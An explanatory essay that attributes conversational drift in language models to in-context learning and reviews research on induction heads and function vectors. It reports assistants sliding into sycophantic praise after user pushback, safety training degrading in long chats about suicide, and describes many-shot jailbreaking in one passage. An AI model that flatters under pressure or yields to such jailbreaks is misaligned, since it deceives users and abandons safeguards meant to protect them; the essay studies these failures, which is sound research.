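# In-context learning as an explanation of how language models drift under conversational pressure

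## The hypothesis and the background it needs

A large language model predicts how a text continues. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned, and these stay fixed while people use the model. Its behaviour can still change during a conversation. An assistant that gave blunt assessments at the start may flatter the user an hour later, and one that declined a request may eventually go along with it. Behavioural drift is this change in how a model answers the same kind of request as a conversation goes on.

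One explanation of drift under pressure is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples or other information in its input without any change to its weights. On this account, every concession the assistant makes stays in the text the model reads before its next reply and serves as an example of how the assistant behaves, so the model continues the pattern.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines drift formally. For a question *x*, an answer *y* and a conversation so far *c*, drift is the difference between p(*y* | *x*), the probability of the answer with no prior conversation, and p(*y* | *x*, *c*), its probability after the conversation. This definition doesn't require pressure, so it covers shifts that follow from reading or research as well as from persuasion.

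At least one large developer has acknowledged that drift has practical consequences. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) concedes that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it may offer an answer that goes against the safeguards. The statement establishes that the problem exists, but OpenAI did not say how often it occurs or what causes it.

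OpenAI has since reported progress in long conversations. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the reliability of its latest models above 95% on a new set of difficult long conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but still described recognising slowly emerging risk as a difficult, long-term challenge. Missing such risk is partly a different problem from drift by example, because the model makes too little use of the earlier conversation rather than too much.

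### How a conversation reaches the model

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes the sequence of tokens as input and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. A reply of a few paragraphs takes hundreds of these rounds. The model's context is all the text it has as input when it produces the next token. In a chat, that includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's own earlier replies.

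The model has access to earlier turns only through the text of the conversation it is sent. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the full conversation with each request. The guide adds that developers can write the earlier assistant messages themselves. An experimenter can therefore change one past reply, keep the rest of the conversation the same, and see how the next reply is affected.

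### Learning from examples

*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the standard case with a short translation example. The context pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends with "goodbye". A capable model continues with the French for "goodbye", although the context contains no instruction to translate. Each pair is a demonstration, or shot, which is an input followed by a response, given as an example in the context.

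Brown, Mann and colleagues made in-context learning famous with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Without updating the weights, they compared its performance with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as would fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100. On a task of removing stray symbols from a word, performance improved with more demonstrations, and larger models gained more from them. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) locates the adaptation within a single forward pass, one run of the input through the network.

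Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its demonstrations or recognises one it saw in training. Recognition would be enough to explain drift. Training text contains plenty of flattery, so after a few examples of it in a conversation, the model need only recognise the sort of text it is continuing.

The term "in-context learning" is also used more broadly. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured it as the improvement in a model's predictions between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, whatever caused the improvement. Lampinen and colleagues count learning from instructions and role play as well as examples. Under definitions this broad, "drift is in-context learning" is nearly uninformative, because almost any useful effect of the conversation would qualify. A narrower, more informative hypothesis is that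 the model learns from *demonstrations* and that its own past replies serve as demonstrations.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream, a running vector at each text position that every component of the model reads from and adds to. An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the residual stream at an earlier position and writing to it at a later one. If a past concession influences the current reply, attention heads have to carry that influence forward.

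Post-training, the training that follows the initial text prediction stage, counteracts the conversation's influence. It gives the model its assistant behaviour and its refusals by making some behaviours more likely and others less likely. These tendencies are stored in the weights, which a conversation can't change, so a conversation can outweigh them but not alter them.

### A writer who wants better reviews

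Suppose a user shows an assistant a series of short stories, one at a time, all about equally good. The assistant says the first is competent but has a weak ending. The user protests that this is harsh, and the assistant changes its assessment to "strong". It calls the next story "strong" straight away, then "nearly publishable" after another protest. By the sixth story, the assistant starts with "exceptional", before the user has objected to its review.

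The case is plausible. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) mentions a user who sought Claude's approval for their writing and eventually asked how intelligent they seemed from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a far too flattering reply. A newer model, Mythos Preview, declined to judge on so little information.

Researchers can also score such a record with the 1-to-5 scale in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), on which 1, the worst score, goes to lavish praise that the user's work clearly does not support. They should score the first verdict each new story receives, because a revised verdict may only reflect the complaint just before it.

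Three things in the record could push those opening verdicts up:

- The user's pressure. Each protest signals what the user would like to hear, and post-training may have left the model inclined to please.
- An explicit instruction, if the user gives one. Someone who asks for encouragement only, and gets it, has not witnessed drift in any interesting sense. The grading rule in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable dynamics in AI, excludes praise that the user explicitly requested, while it does count a changed position after pushback that brings no new evidence.
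- The assistant's past concessions. By the sixth story the context holds five finished examples of a middling story followed by a generous verdict.

Usage statistics are hard to interpret because pressure and concessions grow together in ordinary use. Anthropic found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 18% of guidance conversations where people pushed back and in 9% of those where they did not. The company says this is because it trains Claude to be helpful and empathetic, and pushback combined with a one-sided story makes it harder to stay neutral. That may well be right, but a conversation with more pushback probably also contains more concessions, so the same figures would fit a model that copies its own earlier replies.

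In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models to take sides on 56 controversial claims, then asked again with the opposite view planted in the context. Without a planted view, fewer than 5% of answers departed from a model's usual side. This rose to 18% when the planted view was attributed to the user, and to 28% when it was presented as the assistant's own earlier reply. So the assistant's earlier replies can change a model's answers even when no user is pressing. In the same study's coding tests, however, a wrong solution hurt accuracy more when it came from the user than when it came from the assistant.

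### The three links

The hypothesis is a chain, and it fails if any link does.

1. The conversation supplies demonstrations. A story followed by an inflated verdict has the same form as an English word followed by a French one, even though nobody wrote it as an example.
2. Circuits in the model, meaning groups of components that work together, extract the pattern that the demonstrations share. The best-known candidates involve induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it then.
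3. The evidence accumulates until it outweighs post-training. One generous verdict barely counts against a trained habit of candour, while a dozen might. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats in-context examples as evidence in this way, and finds that behaviour follows an S-shaped curve as they add up, with a sudden shift in the middle.

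The chain is ambiguous because the record in the story example contains at least two patterns, "stories receive high praise" and "when the user objects, the verdict goes up". A model that picks up the first will give each new story a higher opening verdict, while a model that picks up only the second will keep opening at "competent" but raise its verdict faster once the user objects. Both are drift, and both would count as continuing a pattern, but scoring only the final verdicts would not distinguish them.

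### What should be observed if the hypothesis is true

1. Drift should follow the number and consistency of the examples more than the sheer length of the conversation. Ten inflated verdicts should move the next one further than ten mixed verdicts, and ten pages of neutral chat should hardly move it. *Consistency* matters because an example counts only insofar as it favours one pattern over another. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) shows this in a controlled setting, where demonstrations that do not distinguish between two possible tasks add exactly zero evidence, however many there are. Closer to real use, *ContextEcho* (2026) found that the history of real coding sessions shifted models' tone and expressed preferences while content-free text did not. History from an unrelated session worked about as well as the session's own. That counts against length as the cause, though a shift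 in tone is some way from a concession.

2. Editing the assistant's past replies should change the drift, even if every word from the user stays the same. This prediction does the most to separate copying from a wish to please, since the user's pressure is identical in both versions. Two experiments on accuracy point the right way. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum over many turns and rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history held, the worse the models did at turn 100. Length had a cost of its own, because accuracy had slipped by that point even with a flawless history. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) replaced a model's interim replies with neutral placeholders, which brought its final predictions closer to those it made in a standard reference version of the conversation.

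Many current assistants reason at length before answering, and Sinha and colleagues found that models that do this were not affected by their earlier mistakes. This is a serious complication for the hypothesis. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the three commercial models that Nam and colleagues tested, had a reasoning budget, and wrong answers in the context still lowered its accuracy.

3. Disabling the relevant circuits should weaken the drift. The method is ablation, which means switching off a component to see what depends on it. Olsson and colleagues found that knocking out induction heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but for large models their evidence was mainly correlational. A convincing test on drift would also have to show that the model can still judge a story. An ablation that wrecks its judgement altogether would lower the praise for the wrong reason.

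4. Harmful and harmless behaviours should follow similar curves as examples accumulate, because a mechanism that continues patterns has no reason to treat them differently. The main evidence comes from many-shot jailbreaking, which means filling the context with many invented exchanges in which an assistant misbehaves, so that the model does too. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that its effect grows along the same kind of power law as performance on benign tasks. (On a power law, each doubling of the number of examples changes the measured quantity by the same factor.) Similar curves do not prove a shared mechanism, but clearly different ones would be awkward for the hypothesis.

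5. A fresh context should reset the behaviour. Nam and colleagues open with a familiar case, a model that keeps proposing the same failed bug fix until the user starts a new session and gets a working one. This is the weakest of the five predictions. The weights have not changed, so nearly every rival account of drift, including simple loss of attention to early instructions, also expects a reset. A *failure* to reset would be more informative, provided that the new context really is empty. A new chat window does not guarantee that: in rare high-risk cases, ChatGPT now carries short safety notes from one conversation into another.

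## How an induction head continues a pattern

Induction heads are the best-understood mechanism that might carry the influence of past concessions into the next reply. An induction head predicts that the current token will be followed by whatever followed it last time, a rule usually written as [A][B] … [A] → [B].

### The circuit on four tokens

Almost any surname could follow the context "Mrs Dursley thanked Mrs", but the earlier "Mrs Dursley" makes "Dursley" more likely. This example treats each word as one token.

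An attention head computes three vectors at each position by multiplying the residual stream there by matrices of learned weights. The query describes what would count as a match for the current position. The key describes what a position has to match against. The value is the content that the head will move if the match succeeds. For a current position *i* and a position *j* at or before it, the head computes a score:

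s(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ

This dot product multiplies the query and the key entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the two vectors point in the same direction. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(s(i, m))

The head adds up the values in proportion to these weights, passes the total through one more matrix and writes the result to the residual stream at position *i*.

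An induction circuit needs two such heads, one in an earlier layer than the other.

1. Recording the predecessor. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it. At position 2 it copies "Mrs" into the residual stream, in a part of the vector separate from the part that holds the position's own token. Position 2 now carries two facts: its token is "Dursley", and "Mrs" came before it. Position 3 likewise carries "thanked" and, as its predecessor, "Dursley".
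2. Matching. In the later layer, the induction head's query at position 4 comes from the current token, "Mrs". Its keys come from the predecessor records, not from the tokens themselves. Only position 2 has "Mrs" on record, so only its key fits the query.
3. Attending. Suppose the score is 5 for position 2 and 0 for the other three positions. Softmax then gives position 2 about 98% of the attention.
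4. Copying. The value at position 2 represents "Dursley". The head writes a vector at position 4 that raises the logit of "Dursley", which is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Adding 3 to a logit multiplies the odds by about 20, so a token that stood at 1% would rise to about 17%.

The scores in steps 3 and 4 are invented, but the steps are real. The earlier head records "Mrs" one position later, at position 2, and the induction head attends to position 2 because of that record. "Dursley", the token at that position, affects only what the head copies from there. The circuit needs two layers because a single head compares two positions, and without the earlier head's record, position 2 holds no trace of "Mrs".

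The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training, so it doesn't depend on memorised statistics about which words tend to follow which. Olsson and colleagues therefore test for induction heads by showing the model the same random sequence of tokens twice, so that ordinary knowledge of language doesn't help. A head qualifies if, during the second copy, it attends to the token that followed the current one in the first copy (prefix matching) and its output raises that token's logit (copying).

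Induction heads are defined by their behaviour, and the mechanism that produces it varies. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different mechanism, in which an earlier head finds the previous "Mrs" and copies its position in the text, and the induction head then moves that position forward by one.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested how well the textbook description accounts for real heads, in a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their work. He replaced the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions and measured how much of each head's contribution remained. Always attending to the previous token recovered 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, exact [A][B] … [A] matching recovered about 65%, and matching on two preceding tokens instead of one added another 10%. So about a quarter of the induction head's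 contribution came from something other than literal matching, even in these very small models.

### The case that these heads drive in-context learning

The same group had earlier found the circuit in two-layer models. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads may be responsible for most in-context learning in language models of any size. They studied 34 transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, ranging from models with a single layer to one with 13 billion weights, and saved snapshots of each during training.

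Their in-context learning score was how much lower the model's loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. Loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Early in training, the difference was under 0.15 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of loss. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

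After the jump, models were much better at completing "Dursleys" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where the name recurs. But they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The error is small, but the drift hypothesis depends on errors of this kind, in which the model follows a precedent in its context that no longer applies.

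Olsson and colleagues gave six lines of evidence:

1. Timing. Induction heads appear in the same window as the jump, and the training loss shows a visible bump there. One-layer models, which can't form the circuit, show neither the jump nor the bump.
2. A changed architecture. They built models in which each key could blend in the key of the preceding token, which makes the separate previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models of this kind did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it sooner than usual.
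3. Ablation. Judging by what small attention-only models lost without their induction heads, almost all of their in-context learning came from these heads.
4. Abstract behaviour. Some heads in the 13-billion-weight model pass the random-token test and also translate or sort phrases into categories.
5. Mechanism. A head that copies what followed last time is bound to help with later tokens, and in the two-layer attention-only model that the group had reverse-engineered there was no serious rival explanation.
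6. Continuity. The measurements look much the same in small and large models, so the simplest assumption is that the mechanism is the same too.

They also graded the evidence themselves, separately for the claim that induction heads contribute something and for the claim that they contribute most:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
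| Most of in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The models in the first two columns differ in whether they have MLP layers, which sit between the attention layers of a normal language model and transform the vector at each position separately. Without MLP layers, a model's output is close to the sum of what each head contributes, plus a term that depends only on the current token. Anything the model learns from context must then come from the heads, so removing a head gives a fair measure of its share. With MLP layers, a head can also matter through what later layers do with its output, so removing it measures its share less reliably.

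The large models were not ablated, because the compute needed for a full set of ablations grows faster than model size. The remaining evidence is mostly about timing and comes from about 15 snapshots per model. Olsson and colleagues note a confound, which is that the jump may mark the point at which a model first combines heads across layers. Induction heads would then be one of several results of that change. Over 75% of the final in-context learning score forms in the window, so induction heads could be responsible for that share, but their actual contribution was not measured.

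The score ends up at about 0.4 nats in both a tiny two-layer model and the largest model, although the largest is plainly better at using context. Large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measurement starts. Switching off most *other* heads also raises the score, apparently because the damaged model is worse at ordinary prediction and has more to gain from the context.

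The architectural change is more persuasive than the timing. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, points out that ablating a head in a finished model shows only that the model depends on the head at that point, not that the head's formation produced the ability. Making the circuit easier to form, and then seeing the ability appear where it never had before, comes much closer to showing that it did. But Olsson and colleagues made this change only in models of one and two layers.

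### Removing the heads from larger models

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, a 2026 study of recall from lists, fills part of the gap by testing post-trained chat models. After recalling an item, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recalled the next one on the list with a probability of 0.98. Removing 50 of its induction heads lowered this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. Base versions of the models showed the same qualitative pattern, so the dependence on induction heads survives post-training, at least for the task closest to literal copying.

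Two other results complicate any attempt to stop drift this way. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, a 2025 study of LLaMA-3.1-8B, reports that removing one induction head made little difference on inputs that contained a pattern, but that removing several easily broke the model. In a test on drift, a broken model could be mistaken for one that no longer drifts. The random-head comparison in the list experiment partly guards against this mistake.

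MLP layers are the other complication. *Reading Without a Reader*, a 2026 study of eight small open models, confirms that removing the strongest induction head reduces in-context copying, but removing the MLP block in the same layer had a comparable or larger effect. In the smallest model, the copying score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the block. Copying therefore appears to need the induction head but also to depend on other parts of the model.

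### How the heads form

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used two-layer attention-only models to study why the ability arrives so suddenly. Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters with arbitrary labels, then repeated one of the characters, and the model had to give its label. The labels changed from one sequence to the next, so memorising them did not help. For a long time the models guessed between the two labels shown and were right half the time. Then accuracy rose quickly to almost 100%.

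To see what was holding the models back, Singh and colleagues fixed parts of the circuit in their finished state from the start of training and watched the remaining parts develop. They found three subcircuits:

- recording the preceding token
- matching the query against that record
- copying the label to the output

Each of the circuit's three parts improved smoothly when the other two were fixed in place. When all three had to develop together, the circuit plateaued for a long time and then changed suddenly. This would make sense if the circuit's usefulness were roughly the product of its parts' strengths. With each part at a tenth of its final strength, the circuit would be at a thousandth of its final usefulness, and improving one part alone would help little until the other two were stronger.

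The same experiments show that ablating heads one at a time can hide their importance. Several heads in the second layer had learned to do induction, and they were redundant. Removing even the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about 1%, yet that head on its own could reach 98%. This fits the result in LLaMA-3.1-8B, where removing a single head also made little difference.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, turned this picture into mathematics. Their task is also synthetic. The context holds N pairs of an item and a label, then one of the items again, and the model must produce its label. They simplified the model to two attention layers with one head each and no MLP layers. They then proved that training from zero weights, on data with no preferred direction, can move the weights along only 19 dimensions, however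 large the model is. In practice just three of the 19 grew to a substantial size:

- α makes each label's position attend to the item before it, which is the job of the previous-token head.
- β matches the final item against those records.
- γ passes the retrieved label to the output.

When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three dimensions to change, the induction head emerged in much the same way, but slightly faster. The dimensions correspond closely to the three subcircuits that Singh and colleagues had found by experiment.

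They also proved, under further assumptions about the inputs, that output emerges first, then matching, then the record of the preceding item. A finished circuit uses them in the reverse order. Output can emerge first because untrained attention is spread over the whole context and returns an average of everything there. That average includes the correct label, diluted by a factor of about N, so passing it on improves the prediction slightly. Matching depends on this weak signal and on an equally diluted record of which item came before which label. The two dilutions multiply, so the training signal for matching is proportional to 1/N², and the time matching takes to emerge grows with N². Once output and matching are in place, the record of the preceding item emerges quickly.

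Total training time therefore grows with the square of the context length, measured here as the number of pairs. If the training sequences hold twice as many pairs, the head takes about four times as long to form. This scaling applies only to training and does not mean that a finished model needs four times as many examples in a conversation that is twice as long.

Nor does the quadratic law predict what happens in natural text, where longer contexts appear to help. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on web text and fitted a formula for the number of weight updates U before induction heads appear:

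U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Here B is the number of sequences in each update, C is the context length and T is a constant. Model size did not matter. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values for models from 50 million to 7 billion weights. Under the formula, doubling the context length reduces the number of updates by about 35%, but each update covers twice as much text, so the total number of tokens rises by about 30%.

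Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another synthetic recall task, and their explanation probably applies here too. A longer context makes retrieval harder because it adds distractors and puts the relevant token further away. In natural text, it also provides more tokens per update and more repeated word pairs, and these benefits seem to outweigh the difficulty. Muşat and colleagues study the difficulty without these benefits.

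Induction heads need repeated pairs of tokens to form. In a further experiment, Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which they controlled how often a token reappears and how reliably the same token follows it. No induction heads formed if either was too low, and reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Ordinary writing has enough of both because it is full of names and stock phrases.

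The timing and suddenness of the change depend on the setting more than the early work implied. In models of about a billion weights, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that the circuit was complete after about 6 billion tokens of one training dataset but only after 20 to 23 billion of another. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the influential training samples were spread evenly over training, so no special burst of data sets off the change. The heads kept developing even when the experimenters masked 95% of the samples in the critical window.

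Induction heads form during pretraining, in large models perhaps 1 or 2% of the way through. A chat model can therefore continue patterns long before post-training teaches it to refuse requests or be candid, and this order matters more for drift than the exact timing.

### Matching what is similar

Olsson and colleagues proposed a "fuzzy" version of the pattern, [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], in which A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B. This version could explain drift better than literal copying, since people rarely make exactly the same request twice. The matching score is a dot product, so a key that is similar to the query but not identical still gets a fairly high score. If earlier layers give related things similar vectors, the same circuit can match meanings instead of words.

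Olsson and colleagues found heads in their largest model that behave this way, including one that translates. Given a sentence in English and then in French and German, this head attends to the word in the earlier version whose translation should come next, following differences in word order. Its attention fits the theory better than its output does, scoring 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. They suspect that later layers have to process its output further.

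Another head matches lines by invented category, even when they have no words in common. Each line of the text pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, and ends in a number that depends on the combination, as in "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2". At the colon of a new line, the head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. For example, if the new line has a month and a bird, the head attends to a line with a month and a fish, and mostly not to one with a colour and a similar animal.

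These same heads also copy random tokens, so a shared mechanism is plausible, but this is an inference from a few chosen examples. Olsson and colleagues wrote that they were "not yet able to prove mechanistically" the general claim that induction heads complete patterns by analogy.

The same token may have been followed by different continuations earlier in the text, so an induction head also needs a way to select among them. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "context matching heads", which help induction heads attend to the continuation that fits the current context. Removing just one context matching head made a later induction head substantially worse at selecting the right continuation.

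### Back to the story reviews

Suppose the assistant in the story example wrote "Overall, this story is strong" in each of its last few reviews. When it writes "Overall, this story is" in the next review, an induction head will raise the probability of "strong". This follows from the established circuit, but these experiments don't show how much the effect would matter in a large chat model relative to everything else that influences the choice of word.

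Extending this mechanism to drift is conjecture. A\* would have to be something like "a middling story that awaits a verdict", so that a new story about a lighthouse matches an old one about a divorce, and B\* would have to be generosity rather than a particular word. The nearest precedent is the head that sorts months and fruits, but the lines it sorts follow rigid templates, and its answers are single digits that it can copy exactly. None of the heads that Olsson and colleagues describe copies an attitude such as generosity.

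Even if the conjecture is right, copying alone would not explain why the praise keeps *rising*. An induction head raises the probability of text that is already in the context. It could carry "strong" from the revised verdict on the first story to the opening verdict on the second, but this would not explain the change from "strong" to "nearly publishable", which in the example comes after another protest. It seems likely that the user's pressure pushes the verdict up and copying keeps it from falling back when the next story arrives.

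The record contains two patterns, praising stories and backing down after objections. Which one the head continues would depend on what its query matches. A head that matches on the story alone could copy either the first verdict or the revised one, and the more often generous verdicts have followed stories, the more it would attend to them.

An induction head may also be unable to copy a generous way of judging, since that is closer to a task than to a word. Tasks appear to depend largely on the heads that produce function vectors, and *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds little overlap between those heads and induction heads.

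## From copying words to adopting a behaviour

An assistant that has drifted into flattery will flatter the author of a new story, sometimes in words it has not used before. An induction head can copy the word "strong" from an earlier review, but praising a new story in a new way requires a disposition, which is a general way of responding that the model applies to whatever comes next.

Much simpler tasks have the same gap. *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a context that pairs France with Paris and Spain with Madrid, then ends with Japan. A capable model continues with "Tokyo". Exact matching finds nothing to copy because "Japan" has not appeared earlier in the context. Fuzzy matching would find the other two countries, but copying what followed them gives "Paris" or "Madrid". "Tokyo" has to come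 from the model's weights, and the demonstrations only show that the model should retrieve a capital rather than, say, a currency.

### How far copying can stretch

Induction heads are more flexible than the textbook rule suggests. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* reports experiments on three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights. The models read chunks of random tokens, each with the same tokens in a different order, so the token that followed a given token depended on the chunk. They learned to predict these sequences from context alone. Some induction heads in later layers came to attend to the token that had come next in the right kind of chunk, while those in earlier layers did not. When the experimenters switched off all the induction heads, the two smaller models predicted no better than chance and the largest did much worse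 than before. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

The same selectivity appears in English. One test text mentions San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco and the Golden Gate Bridge, then the Alamo again, and ends at "San". A later induction head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early one attended to both about equally. A head like the later one might pick out the verdict that followed an objection and ignore the one before it. However, "Antonio", unlike "Tokyo", was already in the text.

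### A vector that stands for the task

In October 2023 two groups proposed that the model condenses its demonstrations into a single internal vector that represents the task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, split in-context learning into two stages:

θ = A(S), then output = f(x, θ)

Here S is the set of demonstrations, x is the new input and θ is the vector. The earlier layers perform A, which turns the demonstrations into θ. The later layers perform f, which applies θ to the new input without using the demonstrations directly.

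Nothing in the architecture forces this split, because every layer has access to the whole context. Hendel and colleagues tested it in three steps:

1. They gave the model demonstrations of a task, then an unrelated dummy input such as "plum" and an arrow that marks where the answer should go.
2. They recorded the residual stream at the arrow in a middle layer. This vector could not contain the answer to the real question, which the model had not yet received.
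3. They ran the model again with only the real question and an arrow, and replaced the residual stream at the arrow with the recorded vector.

Across 18 tasks and seven open models, this procedure kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy the models had with the demonstrations in the prompt. With neither the demonstrations nor the vector, the models kept only 10 to 20%.

Hendel and colleagues also tested what happens when the vector conflicts with the demonstrations. In one test, the demonstrations called for the last item of a list, but they inserted a vector from demonstrations that called for the first. The model gave the first item 78% of the time, even though the original demonstrations were still in its context. By that layer, the vector therefore affected the output more than the text it normally summarises. If drift works this way, changing the vector should change the assistant's behaviour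 without any edit to the conversation.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the vector to particular attention heads and gave it the name function vector. They first recorded each head's average output over many prompts that demonstrated a task, such as giving antonyms. Then they shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, which hid the task, and restored one head at a time to its recorded average. A head's score is how much this helps:

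score(h) = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head h restored) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, they took the ten highest-scoring heads out of 448. The function vector for a task *t* is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task:

vₜ = Σₕ āₕ,ₜ

They added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network and measured accuracy on six tasks:

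| Model | Shuffled demonstrations | With vector | No demonstrations | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions the model answers correctly with ten intact demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

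The vector also works in text that doesn't resemble a list of examples. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J an unfinished sentence about what a word usually means. The model produced the word's antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it. A disposition would also need to work across different kinds of text, since the next request in a conversation rarely has the same form as the last.

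Adding the vector in a late layer had much less effect. This suggests that later layers still have to compute the answer, because the vector does not contain it.

### From many demonstrations to one vector

*Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, a 2025 study of Gemma-2 2B, helps to fill in how the vector comes about. Together with the earlier results, it gives the following account of the country task:

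1. Summarising. As the model processes each demonstration, information about the pair collects at its last token. The position of "Paris" comes to represent the pairing of France with Paris as well as the word itself.
2. Combining. At the position where the new answer should begin, certain heads attend to these last tokens and add up what they find. Todd and colleagues saw this pattern in their top ten heads, which attended mainly to the answers in the demonstrations.
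3. Directing. The sum enters the residual stream as the function vector. Later layers combine it with "Japan" and retrieve "Tokyo".

*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) found that the summaries of later examples also contain information from earlier ones, especially the one just before. The routes it traced between tokens accounted for at least 90% of the model's performance.

How the summaries combine is less certain. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations and works like one representative demonstration. If so, six generous reviews would affect the seventh much as a single typical generous review would. Attention weights sum to 1, so further examples might make the vector more typical without making it stronger. The conjecture would then explain why consistency matters, but it would need an addition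 to explain why adding consistent examples increases the effect.

The vector also seems to be short-lived. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that effective function vectors tend to be active only at the colon just before an answer. This suggests that a drifting assistant rebuilds its flattering state from past concessions each time it begins a verdict, rather than carrying that state from one message to the next. In the same study, function vectors failed to make Gemma 3 models perform a task without demonstrations, so the 2023 results do not transfer to every newer model.

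Models appear to process explicit instructions and demonstrations through partly different mechanisms. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that the attention heads most useful for inferring a task from instructions play only a minor role in inferring it from demonstrations. In the story example, a request for encouragement and a history of encouraging reviews could therefore produce the same praise through different heads.

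### Which heads few-shot learning depends on

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt directly compared induction heads and function-vector heads, which had until then been rival explanations of in-context learning. They studied 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion weights: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B.

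They gave every head two scores. The induction score comes from the usual prefix-matching test on repeated random tokens, averaged over 1,000 sequences. The function-vector score uses Todd and colleagues' method, with ten demonstrations in each prompt and 100 prompts for each of 37 tasks.

The top 2% of attention heads by induction score were mostly different from the top 2% by function-vector score. Seven of the 12 models had no overlap, and the other five had 5 to 15%. Induction heads were in early to middle layers, and function-vector heads were slightly deeper. The scores were still related, since in most models the top heads on one ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other.

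This correlation complicates ablation, because removing the best induction heads also removes some fairly good function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran their ablations twice. Both times they replaced the output of 1 to 20% of the heads with its average, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each. They chose the function-vector heads for these ablations using 26 other tasks, to avoid testing on the tasks used for selection.

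- In the first round they removed heads by score alone. Removing function-vector heads hurt accuracy more than removing induction heads, but removing induction heads still hurt more than removing random ones.
- In the second round they spared the top 2% of the other kind. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads now did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

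So most of the damage attributed to induction heads in the first round seems to have come from heads with both properties. The two kinds of head had similar effects in the smallest model, which has 70 million weights, and the gap between their effects widened as models grew.

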